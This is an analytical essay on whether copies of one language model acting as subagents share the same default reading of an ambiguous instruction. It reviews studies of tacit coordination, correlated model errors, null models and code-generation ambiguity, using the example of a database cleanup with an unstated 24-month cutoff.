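The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Random picks would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100 and match far more often. A model's default reading could be a focal point for subagents that can't talk to each other.

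In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from an older experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. Depending on the version of the task, players were asked to just pick an option, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with the partner. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

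The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. A score of about 1 means players match about as often as they would by choosing at random. On a question with five options, 2.5 means half of all pairs match, and 5 means all of them do. The table gives the average scores that Aharon and colleagues report for people and for two families of open models, with no hints in the prompt. Each family's score combines answers from two or three versions with about 70 billion parameters each.

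| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" rows are the closest to the database job, because nobody tells the job's forty subagents that their cutoffs should match. When people are free to pick, their choices are almost random, while models agree about twice as often as chance. Asking for coordination increases agreement a great deal among people but only a little among models. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from habit, which subagents would have even if no one asked them to coordinate. Their agreement is still far from complete. Copies of a single version might agree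 more than these mixed versions do, but the averages don't show by how much.

In Aharon and colleagues' pooled results for all the main models, including OpenAI's GPT-oss, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions when told to coordinate. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when simply picking. On another question, people settled on Florida out of five North American states and provinces, but the models tended to choose whichever was listed first, which produced little agreement because the order changed between runs. Subagents whose briefs come from one template would see the options in the same order, so choosing the first one might work better for them.

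More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer explanation and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list, while people mostly chose 2000 or a year that may have been significant in Nottingham.

Subagents need to match their principal as well as one another, and the principal is usually a person or a group of people. If the subagents all choose chocolate, they have found a focal point, but that doesn't help a principal who wanted money. Aharon and colleagues also scored a mixture of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. Under the instruction to coordinate, the mixture scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

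A language model matched people better in a game about dividing up disks on a board. Two players silently assign each disk to one of themselves. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Based on earlier recorded games, two students earned about 51.5 points between them, while a language model paired with the students' recorded choices earned 60.8. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearest player earned 65.6 with the students. Distance gives both players an obvious rule to follow, unlike an expression such as "inactive accounts".

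### Misreadings along a chain

A brief may pass through several agents before one of them acts on it, and each can lose part of what the principal meant. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this with a short formula. If each hop preserves the intent with probability 1 − ε, the share of intent lost after *k* hops is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

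With ε = 0.03, the loss is 14.1 percent after five hops and 26.3 percent after ten. The 3 percent is illustrative, and Darapaneni and colleagues list how such losses build up in real chains as an open question.

The formula assumes that every hop has the same rate of loss, that losses at different hops are independent, and that no later hop recovers what an earlier one lost. If the intent consists of a hundred details, for example, each hop might lose 3 percent of those that remain. But if all the agents run on one model and always misread the same three details, the first hop loses those three and later hops lose no others, so the total loss stays at 3 percent however many hops there are. This is an inference from changing the independence assumption, and Darapaneni and colleagues do not report it.

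It also requires that agents never drop anything by accident and that a detail which survives one hop will survive the next, even though each agent may rewrite the brief in its own words. A mixed case is more plausible. If the model always misreads two of the hundred details and each hop loses a random 1 percent of the others, the total loss is 6.8 percent after five hops and 11.4 percent after ten. The benefit is also smaller in short chains. Over the two hops from a user through an orchestrator to a subagent, independent losses total 5.9 percent, compared with 3 percent if both hops misread the same details.

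Omissions are a harder problem for this argument. Suppose the firm does say 24 months, but the orchestrator's summary leaves the number out. The next agent fills the gap with 12, and later agents with the same default have no reason to question it. If the firm had wanted 12 months, the omission would have done no harm, because the next agent would have restored the right number. A shared default therefore repairs a lost instruction when it matches what the principal asked for, but otherwise overrides it. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain check the work against an independent source. This check is more important for a chain of copies than for most chains, since another copy would probably read the brief the same way.

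### When a shared default is good enough

A shared guess can be slightly wrong and still be better than forty separate ones. In the earlier calculation, with 100 accounts per database for every month of inactivity, independent guesses scattered around 24 months treated about 19,200 accounts wrongly. A shared cutoff that is *d* months off treats 4,000 × *d* accounts wrongly across the forty databases, so it makes fewer mistakes if it is within about 4.8 months of 24. A default of 23 months would make only 4,000 mistakes, but the default of 12 is far outside that range.

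In an experiment on missing hikers, the benefit also depended on where the right answer lay. Aharon and colleagues gave models terrain maps for 65 real incidents and asked where searchers would find the person. Their best prompt about natural movement and landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classified as ending near an obvious feature, the prompt reduced the error by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. GPT-5.5 was given the true location to make this classification, so a search team couldn't use it to decide when to trust the prompt. Similarly, the firm can't tell from its subagents' default guess alone whether the guess is right for a given brief.

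Even if the default is far from the intent, sharing it can be harmless or useful when the error is easy to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture may make bias easier to detect and remove, because each outcome follows directly from one algorithm's ranking. The same is true of a cutoff. Suppose the chance of a wrong reading is 10 percent. If all forty databases share one reading, checking one database shows whether that reading is wrong. If each has its own, four will be wrong on average, and checking five databases will miss every error 59 percent of the time. A shared error is also easier to repair, since changing one number in the orchestrator's template changes it in every brief.

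But someone has to check the shared guess before it causes damage that can't be undone. If a draft report uses a wrong definition, a reader can object and have the subagents run again. Deleted accounts may be impossible to restore, so a single cutoff helps the firm only if someone who knows about the 24 months reads the template before the forty subagents start.

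## The case that agreement between models is overstated

Agreement among subagents is evidence of the model's influence only when it exceeds the agreement independent readers would show. If forty subagents all read "inactive" as 12 months, forty strangers might have done the same, if most people understand the word that way. Researchers disagree about how to estimate that baseline. Nearly all their data come from different models answering questions that have a right answer, so the results bear only indirectly on copies of one model making a choice that has no single right answer.

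### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. The data come from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

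Related models shared more wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 points. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies with different architectures.

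Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and correct for accuracy with a formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with these accuracies would give the same answer. If each is right on 90 percent of four-option questions, both are right 81 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer another 0.3 percent of the time. If they actually agree on 90 percent of questions, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice, so two models that are almost undecided between the same two options count as similar even if they choose different ones. They applied it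 to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The highest figure comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula for the effective number of agents gives 1.2.

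Some of this correlation comes from how error is defined. Every model's error includes the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts aren't. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and are independent of each other and of the events, half of which happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.04, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation for Spiro's models.

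Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from individual people answering the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared lean. The human comparison is also a problem in Kim and colleagues' third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each error was the model's rating minus a person's, so any oddity in that person's judgement appears in the errors of all 20 models.

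### What difficulty can explain

The null model behind Kim and colleagues' comparison treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, and the one behind Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for each model's overall accuracy. Neither accounts for differences in difficulty between questions.

This omission can make a large difference. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two independent models each get 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones right. Each is 50 percent accurate overall, so a null model based on accuracy predicts that they will be right or wrong together half the time. They would actually do so 82 percent of the time, because both usually get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

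Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options accounts for 75 percent of all mistakes and the other two split the rest evenly, independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 59 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the average on HELM. This doesn't show that HELM's questions follow that pattern, but the assumption that all wrong options are equally tempting looks doubtful. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used results from 189 language models to fit a statistical model with separate characteristics for each answer option. It predicted unseen answers better than statistical models that record only right or wrong.

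Jo and colleagues add difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test takers are and how hard the questions are from the same table of results. In its simplest form here, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier questions, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model with an ability of 0 has an 84 percent chance of correctly answering a question with *d* = 1 and a 16 percent chance with *d* = −1. After estimating these numbers, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate the remainders between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail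 together more often than ability and difficulty predict.

On the same two leaderboards, treating all questions as equally hard gave slightly higher correlations than the two earlier measures. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The main version gave every answer option its own difficulty, so the null model could also account for tempting wrong answers. A version with one difficulty per question gave much the same result.

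Goel and colleagues had rejected question difficulty as the reason similarity rises with capability. They grouped questions by the share of models that got them right and found about the same similarity in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest. But they were trying to explain that trend, whereas Jo and colleagues ask how much excess agreement remains once the null model includes difficulty.

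The format of a test can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 mostly small models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for patterns that a single skill per model couldn't explain. The largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, even after Ali moved the options to new letters. This pattern depended heavily on one very small model that answered "A" 81 percent of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements, a borderline excess of unexplained structure remained. It was linked to that same model and to two pairs of near-duplicates, each made up of successive releases of one model. This source of agreement matters less for subagents, because a brief that says "inactive accounts" has no answer letters, unless it lists options.

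### Why similar models can look independent

The smaller correlations do not prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues can't observe a question's difficulty directly, so they estimate it from the models' own results. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard in those estimates.

Their second experiment shows this. They began with only the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably share much of their design and training, and found little correlation beyond noise. As they added models from other companies and re-estimated how difficult the questions were, correlation appeared among the OpenAI models. The OpenAI models' answers had not changed, but the other models had got some of the "hard" questions right.

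Jo and colleagues had more control with a second dataset, on which they trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity showed up once the researchers added other kinds of classifier and, finally, 25 artificial ones whose successes did not depend on the question.

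Difficulty for language models is also only loosely related to difficulty for people. *RIDE* (2025) finds a rank correlation of about −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and the average accuracy of language models. Models do worse on problems that people find harder, but with many exceptions. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that difficulty estimated from one model's errors probably mixes the question's own difficulty with that model's weaknesses. A null model built from such estimates can therefore hide the bias it is meant to detect.

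### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any set of models, some null model accounts for all of the agreement. For example, two models might both be right on the same 60 percent of questions and both wrong on the rest. If each question has a hidden type, either "both succeed" or "both fail", then each model's chance of success given the type is 1 or 0, and learning one model's result adds no information about the other's. The models are therefore independent given the type, even though they always agree. For *m* models, one type for each possible pattern of successes and failures is enough, so at most 2ᵐ types are needed.

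A related theorem shows that if increasingly rich null models can fit the observed data as closely as we like, the average covariance left between any two AI models goes to zero. Jo and colleagues saw this in practice when they described each AI model with up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, and the leftover correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero.

The theorem shows that the data alone cannot determine how rich the null model should be. It does not show that the agreement is harmless or accidental, because the type "both fail" only renames the pattern it is supposed to explain. Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts base the null model on a theory of what independent models would have in common, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

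Jo and colleagues apply this to the leaderboards by giving each model two abilities. On HELM, the two abilities nearly reduced to overall accuracy, and they leave open whether these models are independent or just too similar for the test to work. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families, rather than their overall accuracy or the types of question they were good at. A second ability would account for this pattern, but Jo and colleagues think a null model that includes it would be wrong, because monoculture is about common origin. They conclude that the Hugging Face data contain some monoculture.

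The average level of agreement between models looks overstated, but the extra agreement between close relatives is better supported, and copies are the closest relatives possible. Difficulty that is the same for every model can't easily explain why models from one company agree more than other pairs of similar accuracy. Ali's near-duplicates also stood out after the correction for skill.

### Forty copies and one obvious reading

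For copies, the null model that accounts for difficulty is correct, because the forty subagents have identical abilities and draw their guesses separately. An analyst who treated each subagent's 10 percent chance of choosing 24 months as the difficulty of the brief would find no excess correlation, but the firm would still have 36 wrong databases.

Ali's tests on single models support the assumption of separate draws. In 12 sets of repeated runs, with a fresh random seed for every answer, Ali detected no tendency for questions to come out right or wrong together in the same run. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The models were small and the questions had right answers, but the second finding suggests a risk for briefs made from one template, since a chance feature of its wording could push all forty guesses the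 same way.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. The paper drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80 percent of the samples agreed on 77 percent of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those. In an exploratory check, Claude models repeated some of the same wrong answers more often than a null model predicted. These errors may come from the questions, or from something the two companies' models have in common.

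The firm's remedy depends on this difference. If almost everybody would take "inactive" to mean 12 months, the firm would get nearly the same result from human contractors, and should change the brief. If 12 months is a quirk of one model, using another model might produce a different guess.

### Telling an obvious reading from a model's default

A suitable experiment would use real briefs that leave something open and whose principals had written down what they meant. Each brief would go to many copies of one model, to copies of models from other families, and to people working separately. If the first model's copies chose 12 months and most people did too, the wording would be the likely cause. If people were divided but every model family chose 12, language models would share the default. If the other families were divided too, the default would be specific to the first model.

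Comparing model families only with each other would not be enough, because they learn from much of the same text, and that text also carries human habits. Spiro finds that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' biases varied across five subject areas much as the models' biases did, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to rely on, and the resemblance vanished in later questions. Still, models may agree on a guess because people tend to make the same one.

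The choice of people also matters. Jo and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses a human baseline has to pick a particular population. The firm's own administrators might all choose 24 months because they know the unwritten rule, so comparing subagents with them would measure the effect of the missing context. Measuring the default requires a comparison with competent outsiders who see only the brief. If 15 percent of such outsiders chose 24 months, a group of 40 would get 34 databases wrong on average, hardly better than the subagents' 36. If 40 percent chose it, the group would get 24 wrong, and more of the error would be attributable to the model.

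Recording the principal's intent adds information that neither people nor other models can supply, because a reading that everyone chooses may still be wrong for this firm.

No study appears to combine all these comparisons. The experiment by Aharon and colleagues on coordination without communication comes close in one respect, because it gave people and models the same open choices. When simply told to pick, the models agreed with each other more than people did, and a choice that is also obvious to people can't explain that gap. But the choices were arbitrary, and no principal had an answer in mind.

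The study closest to real work is *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026). They asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration lowers public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Each agent ran the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. The prompt left open many choices about measures, countries and statistical methods. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

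Some choices looked like defaults of one model. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used each method in 70 percent of its runs. On one scale that combined several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people did, which would be a default common to both agents. On four of the single survey questions, however, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

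The study counts against the idea that copies always settle on one method. Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods, and Claude Code ran about three times as many analyses per run as Codex. But two runs may each include many analyses and still resemble each other, so the number of analyses doesn't show how much the copies differed. The study covers a single research question with no division of labour. Because no principal had a particular method in mind, it also can't show how often a shared choice was the wrong one.

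## How often one model settles on a single reading, and how often it is wrong

Some programming tools detect unclear requests by having a model write the same program several times. If the versions behave differently, the tool treats the request as ambiguous and asks the user about it. This works only if unclear requests usually produce disagreement, which Richter and Papadakis tested. Their study is the most direct evidence on how often copies of one model make the same guess, although it used repeated samples from one prompt rather than subagents with their own briefs.

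### How the experiment grouped programs

Richter and Papadakis ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three standard sets of programming exercises: 378 short beginner exercises from MBPP, 164 small functions from HumanEval, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems were published after January 1, 2025, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. Each exercise comes with tests that define what its developer wanted. Earlier studies had produced unclear versions of the descriptions. Each MBPP exercise has an ambiguous version, an incomplete version that lacks a requirement, and a contradictory version whose requirements conflict. The other two sets have one underspecified version each.

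The models wrote up to 25 programs per description at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and near zero the output hardly varies. Programs that give the same results on every test input form one group, and a task counts as collapsed if there is only one group after the last sample.

In the exercise about the maximum of a mixed list, the inputs determine which readings can be told apart. Given 3, 7.5, "apple" and "pear", a program that looks for the largest whole number returns 3, one that accepts any number returns 7.5, and one that picks the last word in alphabetical order returns "pear". Given 3, 7 and "pear", the first two would both return 7 and look like one reading. Claude's samples all accepted any number, so they formed a single group.

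The main results used inputs from the developers' tests. A tool in real use would have to generate its inputs, so Richter and Papadakis also tried 1,000 generated inputs with Claude. Agreement on a wrong program became 3 to 14 percent more common on most sets, because the generated inputs distinguished between programs less well. On LiveCodeBench, such agreement fell by about half.

### How often the samples agreed

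On the unclear MBPP tasks, all ten samples behaved alike in 50 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of flaw in the description. With 25 samples, the range was 24 to 62 percent. On HumanEval, the ranges were 76 to 90 percent with ten samples and 43 to 82 percent with 25. On LiveCodeBench, they were 45 to 53 percent with ten and 43 to 48 percent with 25.

The 24 percent figure for Qwen3 on the ambiguous tasks looks doubtful, because the share was 73 percent with ten samples. If the samples were independent draws under fixed conditions, and 73 percent of tasks gave ten matches in a row, then at least about 46 percent (0.73^2.5) should give 25. Qwen3 also has exactly the same success rates as GPT-4.1-mini on the incomplete tasks at all four sample sizes, which may be a copying error. Without the doubtful figure, the range for 25 samples is 43 to 62 percent. For all three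 models, most of the MBPP shares also fall faster between five and ten samples than independent draws should allow, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general picture.

Even ten identical programs don't prove that a model has only one reading. If *k* samples all agree, a standard bound gives 95 percent confidence that the other readings have a combined probability below

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

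The bound is 26 percent for ten samples and 11 percent for 25. At 26 percent, about ten of forty subagents could read the brief differently. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task.

In another way, the measure understates how much copies share, because it counts a nine-to-one split as disagreement, just like an even one. If the model in the database job chooses 12 months with a probability of 0.85, ten samples will all choose it only about 20 percent of the time. The experiment would usually record "inactive" as a task without collapse, even though an average of 34 of the forty subagents would use 12 months. Tasks with a strong default must therefore be more common than tasks where every sample agrees.

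Unclear descriptions produced more disagreement on average, as the designers of these tools expected. Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency as the chance that two random programs for the same task give different results on a random input. For Claude, they found that inconsistency was 2.79 times as high on the unclear tasks as on the originals.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, found a similar increase on 1,304 exercises, each rewritten in four ambiguous ways. One exercise asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the function could return [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The researchers sampled five programs per description and counted how often two of them had different test results. On the HumanEval exercises, this conflict rate rose with the ambiguous descriptions from 14 to 28 percent for GPT-4 and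 from 7 to 17 percent for DeepSeek-V3. On one exercise, GPT-4 produced five different versions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity makes models write inconsistent code, although 72 percent of GPT-4's pairs of programs and 83 percent of DeepSeek-V3's still matched. Their measure may miss some disagreement, because it counts two programs as a match if they fail the same tests in different ways. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. The two studies' findings are compatible if the samples split several ways on some unclear tasks but all agree on many others, because an average combines both kinds of task.

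### How often the shared reading was wrong

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) is a conceptual paper about models that interpret laws and other contested language. It criticises them for choosing one meaning where several are legitimate, but accepts that they often have to choose one to be useful. The harm depends on how often the choice is wrong.

On the unclear MBPP tasks, all ten samples shared a wrong reading in 23 to 55 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent on the original tasks. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results from ten samples, as percentages. The last column divides the second column of figures by the first.

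| Unclear tasks | All ten alike | All ten alike and wrong | Alike and wrong on the original tasks | Wrong share of unanimous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 46 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 | 58 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 11.1 | 87 |
| HumanEval | 76.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 60 |

When all ten samples agreed on an ambiguous MBPP task, they were wrong nearly half the time. They did much better on HumanEval, where the descriptions include example inputs and outputs that partly make up for the missing wording. The contradictory tasks are an unusually harsh test because no program can satisfy a description that contradicts itself, and a careful human programmer forced to choose one reading would often choose the one that fails the tests.

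Some wrong answers in the table are not misreadings. On LiveCodeBench, the unclear wording made no real difference, since GPT-4.1-mini was unanimously wrong just as often on the original problems. Those problems are hard, and all ten samples can contain the same mistake even when none of them misreads the task. If the MBPP tasks that failed with their original wording would also have failed after the rewriting for the same reasons, the unclear wording accounts for about 12 of the 23 points on the ambiguous tasks and 21 of the 32 on the incomplete ones.

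This correction may go too far, because some original MBPP tasks were already unclear. Richter and Papadakis list twelve, including the mixed list. So the 11 percent on the original tasks includes some misreadings as well as errors of skill, and the study doesn't separate them.

Models may have seen MBPP and HumanEval in training, so Richter and Papadakis cite the newer LiveCodeBench problems as evidence that the failure isn't just a product of memorised answers. But the LiveCodeBench results show only that samples can agree on a wrong answer. The evidence that unclear wording makes this more common comes from MBPP and HumanEval.

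Taking more samples often failed to produce the intended program. At least one of Claude's 25 attempts was correct on 85 percent of the original MBPP tasks, but on only 52 percent of the ambiguous versions. On about a third of the tasks, the ambiguous wording seems to have eliminated the right answer from all 25 attempts. A model with a default this strong might never choose 24 months in forty databases, so the orchestrator would not find a correct guess even if it compared every result.

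The study had no human comparison group. Most people asked for the maximum of a mixed list would probably also pick the largest number of any kind. In the dispute over null models, agreement that people would share wouldn't count as the model's influence.

The added flaws were artificial too. Experts checked them, but Richter and Papadakis accept that the flaws may not represent the gaps in real requests. People mostly leave out what they consider obvious, while a rewriter can remove a requirement that nobody could guess. The measured rates could therefore be too high for everyday requests, though perhaps not for requests from a firm with an unwritten rule.

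All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes from lack of skill. It is less clear whether their defaults would be any weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unanimous across 25 samples more often than the other two models on four of the five sets of unclear tasks. Three models are too few to show a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a more capable model to vary its guesses more.

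### Why agreement is weak evidence

If two programs for the same task give different results on the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into an inequality. If *E* is the chance that a random program gives the wrong result on a random input, and *D* is the chance that two random programs disagree on one, then

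*D* ≤ 2*E*.

The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2*E*. When *D* is above zero, *E* must be too, so disagreement proves error. But when *D* is zero, the inequality doesn't limit *E*. For example, ten programs that all make the same mistake on every input have *D* = 0 and *E* = 1.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the original MBPP and HumanEval tasks, using ten samples at a temperature of 0.6. The samples disagreed on 69 percent of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66 percent of those in HumanEval. About a third of the faulty tasks therefore showed no disagreement, even though most researchers consider the task descriptions clear. Average error was lower on tasks where the samples agreed. On MBPP it was 19 percent, compared with 30 percent over all tasks, and on HumanEval it was 5 percent, compared with 11 percent.

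More samples and a higher temperature both make disagreement easier to find. With GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement exposed 40 percent of the faulty tasks with two samples, 72 percent with ten and 81 percent with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share exposed from 54 to 81 percent. Richter and Papadakis found the same pattern with GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks. The share of tasks with a unanimous wrong answer fell from 19.6 percent with five samples to 11.1 percent with ten and 8.5 percent with 25 on MBPP, and from 52.2 to 32.4 and then 26.4 percent on LiveCodeBench. The same temperature increase reduced that share from 15.1 to 10.3 percent on MBPP and from 38.5 to 30.1 percent on LiveCodeBench.

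These reductions don't mean that more answers were right, because a task drops out of the count as soon as one sample behaves differently, even if every sample is wrong. In the database job, a higher temperature might only change a few of the 12-month cutoffs to 6 or 18 months.

Richter and Papadakis add that outputs alone can't show whether a model missed the other readings or considered them and left them out of its answer. They suggest looking at its reasoning and its internal measures of uncertainty.

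### Clarification that starts from disagreement

Richter and Papadakis then simulated a tool that asks clarifying questions, based on an earlier system called ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several programs for an unclear description. If they behaved differently, it asked about the difference, and another language model with access to the intended program answered as the user. GPT-4.1-mini added the answer to the description and wrote a new set of programs. When all the programs behaved the same way, the tool returned one of them and the conversation ended.

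The tool's questions helped when it asked them. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4 to 46.8 percent after one question and to 51.3 percent after about four, compared with 75.8 percent with the original descriptions. On the incomplete tasks it rose from 32.7 to 51.3 percent, and on HumanEval from 71.4 to 82.9 percent, almost as high as with the original wording. On the contradictory tasks it rose only from 11.2 to 13.8 percent.

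The tool returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11 percent of the HumanEval tasks, 23 to 50 percent of the MBPP tasks and 32 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Better answers from the user couldn't have prevented these errors, which made up 43 to 66 percent of the tasks still wrong at the end, depending on the set.

Some questions were also about the wrong thing. The tool can only ask about differences between the programs it has, so if they all share a basic misreading, it will ask only about details. In the database job, several drafts might disagree about whether to email customers before deleting their accounts, while all of them use 12 months. The firm would then be asked a sensible question about emails, but answering it would not prevent the loss of the accounts.

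Richter and Papadakis report that unanimous wrong answers became more common during the conversations, affecting 37 to 77 percent of the MBPP tasks after one question. The success rate also rose throughout. The increase in unanimous wrong answers mostly reflects how the conversations end, rather than harm done by the questions. The tool keeps asking until the programs agree, so every task it finally gets wrong must end with a unanimous wrong answer. On the ambiguous tasks, the final results were 51.3 percent right and 48.7 percent unanimously wrong, with no other outcomes.

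A language model with perfect knowledge of the goal also differs from a real user, who might misunderstand a question, or might notice it was beside the point and mention the 24 months without being asked. The simulation left out reasons other than disagreement among its own drafts that an agent can have for asking a question.

### Agents with longer tasks

A function written in one attempt is some way from the work of a subagent, which can search folders, run tools and correct itself. The study by Pu and colleagues of agents on long tasks is closer, though each agent worked alone. They removed information from complete instructions, had an agent attempt each altered task three times, and recorded which checkpoints it had passed by the end. They then sorted the gaps by result:

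- *outcome-critical*, if no attempt succeeded;
- *divergent*, if at least one attempt succeeded but the final checkpoints differed between attempts;
- *benign*, if every attempt succeeded.

They set aside a fourth group, "new task", in which every attempt failed in the same way but a judge model judged that the agent had followed the altered instruction.

In the trials on office work, Pu and colleagues deleted details from 13 tasks in a simulated software company, which gave 233 altered instructions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, 146 of the gaps (63 percent) were outcome-critical. Another 54 (23 percent) were divergent, meaning that repeated attempts clearly ended differently, and 15 (6 percent) were benign, meaning that the agent managed without the missing detail every time. The other 18 (8 percent) had created a new task. An agent can sometimes recover a missing detail by looking around,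 for example by listing the files in a folder, which a model that writes a single function can't do.

The 63 percent includes cases where all three attempts failed for different reasons as well as cases where they made the same wrong guess, so it is not a rate of shared misreadings. The checkpoints don't distinguish these cases, since cutoffs of 6 and 12 months would both fail a check for 24. Three attempts are also very few. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of guessing the right cutoff, all three will miss it 73 percent of the time. On four of the 13 tasks, none of the reference models had fully succeeded even with complete instructions, so some of the failures were not caused by the missing details.

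The "new task" group is a problem for studying shared defaults, because Pu and colleagues may remove a case from the benchmark when every copy reads an altered instruction the same way, does what it says and misses what the principal wanted. They told their judge model to reject any answer that relied on an unstated assumption, so a case where the copies assumed a 12-month cutoff would probably stay in as an outcome-critical failure, but one where the request had simply lost its age limits would not.

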